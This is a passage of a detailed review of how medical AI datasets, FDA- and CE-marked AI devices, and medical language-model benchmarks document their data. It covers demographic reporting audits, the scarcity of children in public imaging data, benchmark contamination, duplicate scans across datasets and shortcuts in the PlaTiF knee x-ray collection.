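Three-quarters of the mammography datasets in the audit were private, so outsiders could see only published information about them. The audit's percentages therefore mostly describe what readers can learn from publications about the data used for breast-imaging AI. Looking at the 28 accessible datasets separately would be more useful to researchers who want to download one.

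*Diversity and inclusion within datasets in heart failure* (Laws, Charalambides and colleagues, 2025) identified 72 datasets covering more than two million people in 23 countries. Two reviewers independently screened articles from January 2012 to August 2022, found by searching two databases. Age was reported for 62 datasets (86%) and sex or gender for 61 (85%), but race or ethnicity was reported for only 21 (29%) and socioeconomic status for eight (11%). Only 20 datasets (28%) were fully accessible.

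The article calls the reporting of sex and gender "inconsistent", which seems harsh for 85% unless it refers to confusion between the two terms. The figures are probably high because clinical research papers usually start by describing the patients' age and sex, a habit that people who upload x-ray datasets don't have.

*Demographic reporting in biosignal datasets* (Jiang, Ashar and colleagues, 2024) examined all 175 datasets about people in PhysioNet's open-access database on 6 July 2023, instead of searching the literature. Many were recordings of the heart, muscles or movement. If a dataset's page lacked information, the team checked the original publication.

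| Information | PhysioNet datasets that report it |
|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 142 (81%) |
| Age | 139 (79%) |
| Race | 23 (13%) |
| Ethnicity | 14 (8%) |
| All four | 12 (7%) |
| None of the four | 25 (14%) |

Counting every dataset in one repository avoids sampling bias within that repository, but the results may not hold for others. About half of PhysioNet's datasets came from the United States, and none came from Africa. Some PhysioNet datasets also share patients, because researchers often build small datasets from large ones. Jiang and colleagues kept only one dataset from each group with shared patients for their statistical tests, which left 163, but the percentages above count all 175.

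The descriptions of the small datasets could include only what had been recorded in the large ones. An omission in a popular dataset can therefore lead to a dozen more, which a good description can prevent. PhysioNet has a standard structure for its descriptions, but Jiang and colleagues found no standard for reporting who the participants were. They recommend a compulsory template and a score from zero to four for the four attributes. The template fits Rondina and colleagues' finding that people using general repositories mostly supplied the information requested on a form.

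### Children in public imaging data

Age is one of the attributes that dataset creators report most often, but many datasets that report it include few or no children. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 180 datasets of x-rays, ultrasound and other scans that anyone could download without individual approval. The datasets came from large collections, machine learning competitions, benchmarks and a list of the most-cited datasets.

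For each dataset, the team looked first for every patient's age, then for age bands, then for summary figures in related papers, and finally, if all of these were missing, for a statement that the patients were adults. This gave enough information for 117 datasets. Of the 489,743 patients in them, 4,558 (0.9%) were under 18. Only six of the 180 datasets were exclusively about children, and 25 included both children and adults.

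Children accounted for about 4% of scans in seven American health systems in 2016. The comparison with the datasets is approximate because that figure counts examinations, and one patient may have several. Excluding cancer datasets, whose patients are mostly adults, raised the share of children in the remaining datasets only to 1.1%, so cancer datasets do not explain the gap.

The 117 datasets make up 65% of the total, but this share overstates how often creators report age, because the team had selected only datasets that listed each patient's age for two of the large collections. Elsewhere, 63% of the most-cited datasets, 51% of the competition datasets and 83% of the benchmark datasets had too little age information to use.

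Sixteen of the 180 datasets contained data from earlier public datasets, and in eight of these the people who repackaged the data left out ages that the earlier dataset had included. Developers can also lose age information on a larger scale when they combine datasets to train a general-purpose model. MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, drew on 26 public datasets with nearly 1.6 million pairs of images and outlines, but no information on the distribution of ages. Erdman and colleagues estimated that 14 of the 8,508 patients were children.

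The researchers also used four sets of mainly adult chest x-rays to train models to detect enlarged hearts, then ran the models on x-rays of healthy children aged ten or under. A normal child's x-ray can resemble that of an adult with an enlarged heart, because children's hearts are larger relative to their chests. The younger the children were, the more often the models wrongly detected an enlarged heart, with a correlation of −0.93 between age and the rate of false alarms. Adjusting the contrast of the images did not solve the problem.

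The experiment covers one condition, and the children's x-rays all came from Vietnam, so it cannot show how badly other models would do. It does show that users need to know a dataset's age distribution, because the description "chest x-rays with expert labels" would be accurate for both the adult and the paediatric data.

### Which information is usually missing

The table compares the audits on the attributes that most of them counted. A dash means that the published summary gives no figure.

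| Audit | Datasets | Age | Sex or gender | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 192 | 43% | Under 25% | Under 25% |
| COVID-19 x-rays, best documented | 9 | 67% | 78% | 11% |
| Mammography, corrected | 254 | – | 30% | 13% |
| Heart failure | 72 | 86% | 85% | 29% |
| PhysioNet | 175 | 79% | 81% | 13% (race), 8% (ethnicity) |

In every audit, few datasets report race or ethnicity. Probably even fewer report socioeconomic status, though only the heart failure audit has a figure for it. The share of datasets that report age and sex ranges from under a quarter to more than four-fifths, depending on the kind of data. General descriptions of the images and their purpose are provided most consistently, at least in the nine x-ray datasets. Limitations and likely errors are documented much less consistently, and information about labels was as patchy in the large COVID-19 audit as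 in the four imaging datasets that Muthu and Shalen scored.

The ranking of the items is more reliable than the exact percentages, because the teams used different rules. For example, only 48% of the COVID-19 datasets documented the country people came from, while Jiang and colleagues identified a location for 164 of the 175 PhysioNet datasets (94%). But Jiang's team appears to have accepted authors' affiliations as evidence of location. A stricter rater would have marked the location as blank for some of those datasets, since a university in one country can analyse data from patients in another.

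The attributes in the table also cover only a small part of STANDING Together's 18 documentation items. For example, the headline figures from the COVID-19, mammography and heart failure audits do not cover changes in equipment over time or patient involvement. Alderman, Laws and Palmer worked on all three audits, and Alderman and Palmer are also listed first and second on the article that presents the STANDING Together recommendations. The audits address similar questions, which makes them easier to compare, but because the same people worked on them, they are not independent evidence that these are the right questions.

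*Evaluating Diversity in Open Photoplethysmography Datasets* is a plan for an audit based more directly on the STANDING Together recommendations. Photoplethysmography uses light to measure blood flow, as in pulse oximeters, so skin tone is a concern. Two reviewers will assess each study independently, and a senior colleague will help to settle disagreements. The researchers chose the recommendations because they knew of no widely accepted tool for assessing bias in datasets, and they acknowledge that the recommendations are not a definitive one. A dataset can be well documented and still have a serious limitation, for example if its documentation shows that all its participants were young white men.

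### Not reported, not collected or withheld

An audit usually records a missing attribute as a blank, but the blank can have several causes.

| What happened | Example | What the documentation should include |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody collected the information | A clinic never asked patients about their ethnicity | A statement that the clinic did not ask |
| The creators have it but did not report it | The project's records name the scanner, but the paper does not | The missing fact |
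| The creators withheld it to protect patients | A hospital removed exact ages over 89 | The reason, with grouped figures if these are safe |
| Somebody dropped it while repackaging the data | A competition organiser copied the scans without the ages | A link to the original dataset |

The first cause may be common outside the United States. Only five of the 31 countries represented on PhysioNet had any dataset that reported race. Jiang and colleagues suggest that researchers may report it less where most people belong to one group, and that definitions differ between countries. These differences cannot fully explain the gap, because race was also missing from 81% of the American datasets. Even when researchers report race and ethnicity, the categories can be unreliable. In seven PhysioNet datasets, the creators had reported ethnicity as race or race as ethnicity.

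Privacy concerns explain some of the other missing information. One of the nine x-ray datasets, from Hannover in Germany, provides its images in the NIfTI format for privacy reasons, instead of the usual DICOM format, which stores details of the patient and the machine with each image. The dataset has no information on the machine or how staff took the x-rays, so it lost credit for two items. Its creators could probably have named the machines in a separate document without putting patients at risk.

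Access controls can also keep whole datasets out of an audit. Erdman and colleagues included only datasets that could be downloaded without individual approval, which excluded most of the children's cancer datasets in one large collection. Their finding that children are scarce therefore applies only to freely downloadable data. Hospitals and restricted archives may hold many more children's scans, though developers would have to apply for access.

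In *Structuring Variability in Human Gait Datasets*, Nunes, Moreira and Tavares (2026) reviewed 47 datasets of people walking, 11 of them made mainly for healthcare. They recorded a factor only if the documentation stated it, which avoids crediting creators for a rater's guess. For example, if a video seemed to show different walking speeds but no document mentioned them, they coded speed as "not reported". They had already excluded datasets without essential information about how the creators had recorded or labelled the data, so the review cannot show how common such gaps are.

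Someone who reads only public documents can rarely tell why an item is blank. Auditors should therefore label it "no information found" and use "not collected" only when the dataset's creators confirm it. An auditor with enough time could send each team a short list of its blanks. Even a few replies would show whether teams need better record-keeping, better writing or safer ways to share.

### Counting datasets, patients or papers

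The same missing information can produce very different percentages, depending on whether an audit counts datasets, patients or papers. Suppose one dataset reports the ages of its 91,000 patients, and nine others, with 1,000 patients each, do not report age. Of 100 papers, 25 use the large dataset and 75 use one of the small ones. Ages are then missing for 90% of the datasets, 9% of the patients and the datasets used in 75% of the papers.

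| What the auditor counts | Share with ages |
|---|---|
| Datasets | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Patients | 91,000 of 100,000 (91%) |
| Papers | 25 of 100 (25%) |

All three figures are correct. The first shows how dataset creators behave, the second how much of the available data is usable, and the third which data researchers use. An auditor who wants to know how far poor documentation spreads should count papers, while a developer looking for data would care more about the second figure.

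Erdman and colleagues examined 46 papers from a medical imaging conference and the 62 public datasets those papers cited. Ages were missing from 35% of the datasets but from 85% of the papers. Many authors apparently had access to ages and did not report them, so improving the datasets alone would not have fixed the papers' reporting.

Patient counts are especially easy to misread. In the heart failure audit, 89% of the people in datasets that reported race or ethnicity were recorded as "White" or "Caucasian". That figure covers only 21 of the 72 datasets, so it cannot be applied to all two million people, and a few very large datasets could largely determine it. Counting images instead of patients changes the result again. Among the scans Erdman and colleagues could classify, there was one ultrasound image from a child for every six from adults, but one CT image from a child for every 302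 from adults. All the children's ultrasound images came from a single dataset.

Reviews of papers show how well papers describe their data, but they are often cited as assessments of the datasets themselves. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* covers 201 papers, of which 61% did not give the number of people in their data and only 21% gave any demographic information, while 86% gave the number of documents, such as social media posts or clinical notes. Because the review counts papers, a poorly described collection of posts used in 30 of them would count 30 times. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* also counts studies, and reports that 84% of clinical AI studies worldwide, and 44% of those from the United States, gave no ethnic breakdown. Its total is slightly uncertain because the text gives 390 studies but the counts in the table add up to 396.

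Figures from an audit can change meaning when other authors repeat them. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cites a review that found "major documentation shortfalls" in more than 75% of the most reused COVID-19 datasets. This is probably the audit by Alderman and colleagues, whose summary states only that under 25% of datasets included sex, gender, race or ethnicity. A dataset could lack all of these and still document its labels very well. Before quoting an audit, it helps to check which items the percentage covers and what the auditors counted.

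### Whether newer datasets do better

These audits do not clearly show whether newer datasets are better documented. The COVID-19 datasets were recent when audited, but they reported patients' age and sex far less often than the heart failure datasets, which appeared in articles going back to 2012. However, many of the COVID-19 datasets were assembled quickly from existing images, so the difference may have little to do with how recent they were. There are signs that documentation improved during the pandemic, since the nine best-documented x-ray datasets first appeared in papers from November 2020 onwards.

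The choice of topics has also changed. BraTS, a yearly competition on brain tumour scans, used only adult patients from 2012 to 2022 and added a children's version in 2023. This makes the data more representative, but it does not show that the documentation has improved.

It is also too early to judge the effect of STANDING Together, which published its recommendations in 2023. The heart failure search ended in August 2022, the PhysioNet count in July 2023 and the mammography search in June 2024. Hospital datasets can take years to prepare, so few of the audited datasets could have followed the recommendations from the start.

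PhysioNet would be a good place to look for a trend. Its datasets date from 1999 to 2023, and Jiang and colleagues have published their results for each one. A researcher could group the results by release date and type of signal, then score the datasets added since July 2023 by the same rules. Each family of related datasets would have to count once, because several released close together could look like a change in practice.

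An audit can also be updated continuously. *In the picture* proposes a "living review" of public medical imaging datasets, with a database that links each dataset to what researchers later discover about it. This would suit documentation well, because dataset creators can fill gaps after an audit is published, leaving its percentages out of date.

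## Auditing medical AI products and benchmarks

A hospital choosing software to read scans usually can't see the data behind it. The hospital has the maker's website, perhaps a regulator's summary, and any papers the maker has published. A team choosing a benchmark, a set of cases or questions for comparing AI models, can often download the questions but may not learn where they came from. Auditors can apply a documentation checklist to both products and benchmarks, but they first need to adapt some of the items written for datasets.

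### Adapting the dataset items

Most items on dataset documentation checklists also apply to medical AI products and benchmarks. Auditors need to know where the data came from, which patients they include, who assigned the labels and whether the patients consented. For a product, they have to ask these questions separately about the training data and the test data, because a maker may describe its test patients in detail but say nothing about its training patients.

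Four items need adding or rewriting.

| Item | For a product | For a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The exact task, input, output, patients and users | The ability that a score is supposed to measure |
| Evaluation population | Who was in the tests, with results for each group | The diseases, specialties, languages and countries covered |
| Version | The version tested and the version now on sale | The version of the questions and of the scoring method |
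| Contamination | Patients or sites shared by the training and test data | Test questions that a model may have seen in training |

A dataset's creators can list several suitable uses, but a product's intended use has to be narrow enough to judge the other checklist answers against. For example, a program that marks possible pneumonia for a radiologist to check needs different evidence from one that clears normal x-rays with no radiologist involved.

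The product version matters because makers change their software after a regulator has reviewed it. In the United States, they can agree plans for some changes with the regulator in advance. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found such plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024. If a maker retrains one of these products on data from new patients, the public summary may still describe only the original patients.

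Contamination is harder to document for a benchmark than for a product, whose maker controls both the training and the test data and can keep them apart. A benchmark's creators don't control what other companies train their models on, so they can only report their precautions and any checks they have run.

Checklists for benchmarks also need an item on how answers are marked. Two teams could put the same questions to the same model and report different scores because doctors marked one set of answers and a language model marked the other. Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Eval Factsheets*, argue that datasheets cover the origin and content of data but not the method of an evaluation that uses them. Their form has 27 questions, including one on who or what marks the answers.

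### Radiology products in Europe

The best breakdown of what makers disclose about training data comes from a small European study that is almost four years out of date. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr et al., 2024) covers 14 radiology products from 13 companies, selected in January 2023. All had the CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the EU, and were in class IIb, a medium-to-high risk category.

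The team collected documents from the companies' websites, an independent catalogue of radiology AI, open-access papers with at least one author from the company, and EUDAMED, the EU's device database. EUDAMED listed only four of the products and had nothing on how the makers had designed or developed them. It also put one product, Transpara, in a lower risk class under an older law, so that entry may have described an earlier certificate.

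The 55 questions fell into five groups: intended use, algorithm development, ethical considerations, technical validation, and caveats for deployment. Each answer earned one point if the information was fully available, half a point if it was partly available, and zero if it was missing. Products scored between 6.4% and 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%.

| Public information | Products, out of 14 |
|---|---|
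| Full description of the intended use | 11 |
| Country where the training data came from | 5 |
| Size of the training data and how the maker selected them | 5 |
| Consent (or a waiver) and removal of identities | 4 |
| Demographic and clinical characteristics of the training patients | 3 |
| How people labelled the training data | 3 |
| Manufacturer of the scanners used for the training images | 2 |

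Half of the products had no public information about their training data at all.

In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, scores depended heavily on whether a company had published research. The ten products with papers scored 22.7% or more, and the four without scored 11.8% or less. The rules on sources partly explain this gap, since a company whose only paper was behind a paywall would have received no credit for it. The researchers also spent at most ten minutes on each website, and one person did all the scoring, so the counts for individual questions are more useful than the ranking.

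### Devices reviewed by the FDA

American products are easier to audit in bulk because the FDA publishes a summary for nearly every AI device it authorises. It had authorised 1,614 such devices by autumn 2026, according to *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*.

Three recent audits scored these summaries. Almarie and colleagues covered the devices authorised in 2024, and *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covered those cleared between 1995 and July 2023. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence on the six principles of the international guideline FUTURE-AI (fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability).

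| Audit | Information | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, 691 devices | Sample size | 46.7% |
| | Number of sites | 18.4% |
| | Demographic characteristics | 4.5% |
| Almarie and colleagues, 168 devices | Sex | 43.5% |
| | Race or ethnicity | 15.5% |
| Salih and colleagues, 519 devices | Fairness, such as results by patient group | 25.0% |
| | Traceability, which includes the origin of the data | 8.3% |

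None of the three separately reports the share of summaries that give the source of the training data. The figure for size is easy to misread because the abstract by Lin and colleagues refers to "training sample size", but the results section reports only the sample size of the studies in each summary, without separating training from testing. The number of devices lacking a sample size also differs between the abstract (385) and the results (368), and only the latter matches the printed percentage.

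Almarie and colleagues state in their abstract that 15.5% of summaries "provided demographic data", but that figure covers only race or ethnicity. Counting sex as well raises it to 45.8%. The 4.5% figure for older devices also seems to refer to race and ethnicity, since the audit sorts all 31 devices it counts by their share of patients from minority groups. The fair comparison is therefore between 4.5% and 15.5%, a real improvement but a much smaller one than the jump from 4.5% to 45.8%.

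Salih and colleagues' percentages look better than they should because of the denominator. The team began with 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025, searched them for words such as "bias" and "traceability", and dropped 586 that had no relevant evidence. The percentages describe the remaining 519. If the dropped summaries count as having nothing to report, the results change a good deal:

- fairness falls from 25.0% to 11.8% (130 of 1,105);
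- traceability falls from 8.3% to 3.9% (43 of 1,105);
- the share with no evidence on any principle rises from 24.7% to 64.6% (714 of 1,105).

The second set of figures is the better estimate of how many AI devices disclose this information. Even 3.9% probably overstates how many disclose the origin of their data, because a summary could get credit for traceability by mentioning version control or audit records.

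Reporting on bias has improved. Lin and colleagues found bias assessments in 2.5% of summaries for devices cleared before 2021 and 19.3% of those cleared later. In the newer audit, the share of included summaries with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, but the share with evidence on at least three of the six principles did not change significantly.

Reading a thousand summaries by hand is slow, and the results soon go out of date. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to extract information from 1,227 summaries. Mentions of testing at more than one site had risen from 20% to over 50%. The model matched human annotators on the exact number of sites 82% of the time. That is accurate enough to follow a trend, but a person should still check a result for a named product before an auditor publishes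 it.

*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* covers radiology products approved in Japan. It records only whether each item is present and by design does not rank the products.

### What a gap in the public record means

Information can be missing from a regulated product's summary for any of the several reasons it can be missing from a dataset's documentation, or because the FDA received it but did not publish it. For example, if a summary doesn't mention the patients' ethnicity, the maker may still have analysed it in detail and sent the results to the FDA.

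Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, distinguish between what manufacturers submit, what FDA reviewers evaluate and what the public sees. Law and commercial confidentiality keep much of the submitted and evaluated material from the public. *FDA AI Search* (2026) reports that the FDA has released the entire submission, with trade secrets removed, for about 1% of devices under freedom of information law. For the rest, outsiders have only the summary. *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices* notes that critics sometimes infer weak testing from what may only be limited disclosure.

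Information missing from a product's public summary still counts as a finding, even if the regulator has it on file, because clinicians who can't learn which patients the product was tested on can't judge whether it suits their clinic.

*Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness* describes an earlier pilot that put the European questions directly to the makers of three medical AI tools. The scoring lost much of the benefit of asking them, because "not able to disclose", "unknown" and "no" all earned zero, the same as no answer. A maker that is "not able to disclose" the source of its data may be bound by a confidentiality agreement, and a buyer would want to distinguish that from not knowing the source.

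### Benchmarks for medical language models

The main audit of medical benchmarks is *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which applied MedCheck to 56 benchmarks published between 2018 and 2025. MedCheck has 46 criteria covering five phases of a benchmark: design, dataset construction, technical implementation, validation, and documentation and governance. Each criterion is scored zero, one or two.

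| Gap | Benchmarks, out of 56 |
|---|---|
| No assessment of whether a model can express uncertainty | 51 (91%) |
| No test of whether small changes to the input upset a model | 50 (89%) |
| Contamination not addressed | 49 (88%) |
| No clear maintenance plan | 45 (80%) |
| Data not diverse or representative enough | 37 (66%) |
| No use of formal medical standards, such as disease codes | 28 (50%) |
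| No licence | 22 (39%) |

Contamination can make a benchmark's scores meaningless. Developers train language models on text from the internet, which may include the benchmark's questions and answers. A model can then score well by remembering the answers, so its score is not good evidence of how it would do with a new patient. Benchmark creators can reduce the risk by using only material newer than a model's training data, or by putting a distinctive string of characters in the files so that developers can find and exclude them.

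The 88% includes benchmarks whose creators partly addressed contamination. According to the audit's appendix, 45% of benchmarks never mention contamination, 48% partly address it, and 7% both check for it and act on it. These figures don't quite match the main text, since 7% of 56 is four benchmarks, which would leave 52 with a gap instead of 49. Either way, very few creators handled the problem fully, but about half had at least considered it.

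The benchmarks' links to clinical practice are weak too. Only 21 use highly realistic scenarios, and just one has empirical evidence that its scores are related to performance in real care. Chen and colleagues attribute this to convenience, since exam questions are easy to collect and mark. Well-known benchmarks such as MedQA and MedMCQA consist of exam questions, which usually supply the relevant facts, whereas a doctor has to work out what to ask.

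MedCheck's dataset phase had an average score of 74.7%, the highest of the four phases with comparable reported averages, even though most benchmarks fell short on contamination. Contamination is only one of the phase's 11 criteria, so the average partly hides this weakness.

The scoring also has limits. A language model proposed the first scores and human annotators checked them against the documents, so the model's suggestions may have influenced the annotators. All three annotators scored five of the benchmarks, with good agreement (a kappa of 0.78), but only one annotator scored each of the others before the group discussed doubtful cases. Some criteria also fit parts of the sample poorly. CheXpert, for example, is a chest x-ray dataset from 2019, and its creators could hardly have planned for criteria about language models.

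Annotators scored missing information as zero and gave the lower score in borderline cases. The effect of these rules depends on the criterion. Chen and colleagues included only benchmarks with public data or code, so a benchmark with no robustness test in its files almost certainly doesn't have one. But its creators may have checked for contamination without reporting it.

A later audit suggests that AI benchmarks outside medicine are also poorly documented. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, examined 635 AI benchmarks of all kinds and found a median documentation completeness of 10.7%. Software collected most of the information from catalogues, Hugging Face pages and papers, so some entries may be blank because it missed the information. The figure can't be compared with MedCheck's scores, which come from different criteria and human checking.

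Some newer benchmarks are designed to avoid contamination. *LiveMedBench* (2026) adds clinical cases every week from online medical communities. Models consistently did worse on cases that appeared after their training cutoff. This is consistent with their having seen some of the older cases, but the newer cases could also have been harder. Weekly updates make the version item essential, because scores from March and October may come from different cases. Anyone reporting a result should give the date of the test set and the model's training cutoff.

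## What a complete checklist cannot show, and how to check the data

An auditor who marks an item "present" has confirmed only that somebody published an answer. The labels may still be wrong, and the same patients may be in both the training and test sets. Anyone with access to the files can test for many of these problems directly.

### Good reporting of poor data

Suppose two chest x-ray datasets both report how often their radiologists agreed about pneumonia. The radiologists agreed on 95% of the x-rays in one dataset and 60% in the other. Both datasets get full credit for reporting the rate, so a reader has to look at the documentation, not just the completeness score, to learn that the second dataset's labels are unreliable.

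Medical researchers ran into this problem earlier with reporting guidelines, which were meant to help authors write papers. *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms* describes how researchers increasingly used these guidelines to grade published papers, and sometimes the studies behind them. There was no agreed pass mark. One review might require 70% of the items for a paper to count as well reported and another 80%, and two papers with the same percentage could omit entirely different items. Because a guideline lists the minimum that authors should report, only 100% is strictly adequate, and hardly any published paper achieves it.

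Guideline developers have responded in different ways. The group behind STREGA, a guideline for genetic studies, warns editors not to use it to judge the quality or validity of submitted studies. The TRIPOD group published a separate form for assessors, which splits each item into narrower questions with scoring instructions. For example, a paper gets the point for study design only if it describes the design in its own text, so a reference to another article is not enough.

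A form like this makes scores more consistent, but researchers still need to test whether the scores are valid, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to measure. A researcher could score the documentation of 50 datasets, have experts recheck a sample of labels from each, and see whether the better-documented datasets have fewer label errors. If they don't, a high score is evidence only of careful writing.

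Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) object in *Datasheets Aren't Enough* that the datasheet's open questions come with no standard for a good answer. Their alternative, DataRubrics, rates dataset papers on ten dimensions, including the source of the data, the annotators, their instructions and the checks on their work. Raters choose from defined categories, give a reason and cite the relevant passage. A language model can also do the rating.

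The ratings are hard to get right. Experts rated 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, and a second expert corrected each set of ratings. When researchers used GPT-4.1 mini's output to help re-examine 100 of the corrected annotations, they found that 26% were still wrong. Many of the errors came from confusing labels written by people with labels generated by a model. GPT-4.1 mini made similar mistakes, so the 26% does not show that it is a better rater. The true error rate could also be higher, because the re-examination might have missed mistakes that the experts and GPT-4.1 mini both made.

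DataRubrics has the same basic limit as the datasheet. Its instructions restrict the model's ratings to what is in the paper, so a dataset whose paper describes three rounds of expert review would rate well even if the reviewers had been careless. DataRubrics also suits conference reviewers better than hospitals. Two of its ten dimensions concern languages and one concerns novelty, but none specifically covers consent or which patients are missing.

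### Documentation that does not match the files

PlaTiF is a public collection of 421 knee x-rays from 186 patients at one trauma centre, released in 2026 for AI research. Most of the patients had broken the top of the shin bone (tibia), and experts sorted these fractures into six types. The collection has a published description, an open licence and expert outlines of the bone, so it would earn credit on many checklist items. Na and Ahn (2026), in *Deep Learning for Schatzker Classification on Anteroposterior Radiographs*, opened all 186 patient files and compared them with the documentation.

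| What the documentation states | What the files contain |
|---|---|
| The patients' mean age is 45.88 years | The mean is 43.60 years |
| There are 149 male and 37 female patients | The same numbers |
| Every x-ray comes with a CT image | 150 of the 186 patients have a CT image |
| A spreadsheet gives each patient's fracture type | The type differs from the label in the image file for four patients |
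| Every x-ray has an outline of the tibia | Two outlines have different dimensions from their x-rays |

An auditor reading only the documentation would have marked all of these items "present". A second document in the same download correctly describes the CT image as optional, so a careful reader could have found the CT conflict without opening the data. Finding the label conflicts requires comparing the spreadsheet with the image files. One patient's fracture is labelled type VI in one and type I in the other.

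These errors did little harm in this case. When Na and Ahn removed the four patients, their model's accuracy at telling the six types apart fell only from 0.345 to 0.340. They could not explain the difference in age.

The best argument for documentation here is that users can test specific statements. If the creators had written only "teenagers and adults", nobody could have discovered that the average was wrong. Similarly, the detailed tables for RAMSEs, the Moorfields eye dataset, let readers find the errors in its totals.

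### Overlaps and lost documentation

A team can fully document its own dataset without knowing that other collections contain the same scans. In *Dataset Collections*, Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026) brought together 564,885 3D scans from 1,034 public datasets and found at least 118,487 duplicate pairs, involving 64,888 scans. Pairs outnumber scans because one scan that appears in five datasets makes ten pairs.

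Removing the extra copies shrank the collection by 7.2%, to 524,250 scans, which is a modest loss for training a model. The overlaps are a bigger danger to testing because they were widespread. When the 782 datasets from the OpenNeuro repository are counted as one, 136 of 253 datasets shared scans with at least one other, and 107 of those 136 formed a single connected group.

Dataset names often don't show that two datasets share scans. For example, FLARE23 and DAP-Atlas both include scans from AutoPET. A developer who trained a model on FLARE23 and tested it on DAP-Atlas might believe that the test was independent. Scans can also be reused through several generations of datasets. The liver scans in LiTS are in both CT-ORG and AbdomenCT-1K, both of which were later used in AbdomenAtlas 1.1.

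#### How the researchers found the duplicates

The checksum in a Croissant record changes when somebody saves a scan in another format, even if the picture looks identical. Kirchhoff and colleagues therefore used a perceptual hash, a short code that stays similar when the picture does. Their program calculates it in four steps:

1. Shrink the scan to a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 cells.
2. Find the median brightness of the 4,096 cells.
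3. Record for each cell whether it is brighter or darker than the median.
4. Compare the resulting codes, and flag two scans as duplicates if no more than 100 of the 4,096 values differ.

The unadjusted method found 56,051 pairs. The other 62,436 came from adjusting the method to particular datasets and from tracing overlaps by hand, so more than half of the total depended on knowing something about the datasets' history.

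The team then checked 5,000 pairs themselves. Of 1,000 that the program had flagged, 989 were real duplicates. Of 4,000 that it had considered possible matches but not flagged, 974 were also duplicates, many of them different versions of the same scan. The program therefore rarely flags a pair wrongly but misses many duplicates. It can also miss a match when a scan has been rotated, flipped or cropped.

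#### Recording the links between datasets

Since no program will find every duplicate, Kirchhoff and colleagues want teams that combine datasets to record the connections as they make them. Their proposed format, MAP (Metadata for Aggregation and Provenance), is a short file that software can read. It lists the datasets in a collection, their known overlaps and what the team did about duplicates. For each dataset, it also records its source and licence, whether the team used all or part of it, and how the team changed it.

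The datasheet and the STANDING Together recommendations already cover source datasets, but usually in prose. MAP would let a program follow the links from one dataset to the next. Its weakness is that the people who assemble a collection may know only the name and citation of each dataset they include. MAP will work better for new collections than for existing ones, whose links are already hard to trace.

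For older data, the project's website lets users compare hashes of their scans with about 526,000 hashes from public datasets. Hospitals can calculate their hashes on their own computers, so they don't have to upload any images.

#### Copies that lose their documentation

When somebody uploads a copy of a dataset, they may not include its datasheet, even if it is a good one. Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024) examined 30 highly cited datasets, ten of them medical, and their versions on Kaggle and Hugging Face in *Copycats*. They found duplicates, vague licences and missing metadata. Uploaders often keep only the images and disease labels, which are all a training program needs. They drop the patients' ages and sex, and sometimes the patient numbers.

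Corrections get lost in the same way. The website of LIDC-IDRI, the collection of chest scans, announces errors and updated labels in red type, but someone who downloads a copy from another site will probably never see these notices. Auditors should therefore name the exact copy they assessed, since a good score for the original does not apply to other copies.

The ten medical datasets are too few to estimate how common these problems are. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues chose them by citations in an online catalogue, and some they had expected to find, such as BraTS, were not among them.

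### The same data can suit one task and not another

PlaTiF could be used to train a model either to detect whether a patient has one of the six types of fracture or to tell the types apart. The documentation is the same for both tasks, but the data suit one much better than the other.

Of the 128 patients with one of these fractures, 126 have a CT image. Of the other 58 patients, only 24 do. The likely reason is that doctors order a CT scan when they suspect this kind of fracture. A rule that never looks at the x-ray, "no CT image means no fracture of these types", therefore does surprisingly well. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares it gets right in the two groups, is

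(126/128 + 34/58) / 2 = (0.984 + 0.586) / 2 = 0.785.

Na and Ahn also trained a simple model on 12 facts about each patient's record, such as age, the size of the images and whether there was a CT image. It scored 0.814 without analysing the x-rays. A neural network that did analyse them scored 0.833, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The network had no access to the CT information, so it did not use this particular shortcut. But a developer who reported only the 0.833 would make an easy task look like a success in reading x-rays. With only five repetitions, the comparison does not prove that the two models are equally good.

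Almost all patients with one of the six types have a CT image, so its presence does not help tell the types apart. On this task, the simple model's score fell to 0.177, barely better than guessing (0.167), while the network scored 0.345. That is too low for clinical use, but it is evidence that the network learned something from the images. A single documentation score for PlaTiF could not have distinguished these tasks.

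While developing STANDING Together, Alderman and colleagues similarly concluded that people can identify bias in a dataset only if they know its intended use, so they wrote separate recommendations for dataset creators and users. They accept that regulators or funders may make the recommendations compulsory. Entering "no" in a spreadsheet would still not be enough, because they want a team that cannot meet a recommendation to explain why and to highlight the gap as a source of uncertainty that could contribute to harm.

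#### Whether scores encourage box-ticking

Winata and colleagues warn that metadata requirements at conferences can become a formality, because authors give vague answers and reviewers lack the time to question them. This is plausible, but they argue it in a position paper and did not measure it.

A European cancer project offers some evidence of how people respond to scores. *A Multi-Dimensional Framework for Data Quality Assurance in Cancer Imaging Repositories* (Tsave, Kosvyra and colleagues, 2025) assessed the records that hospitals supplied to INCISIVE, a shared repository of scans and clinical data. One score was the share of values in the right format and range. After seeing the first results, data collectors corrected the older breast and bowel cancer records, and the scores rose.

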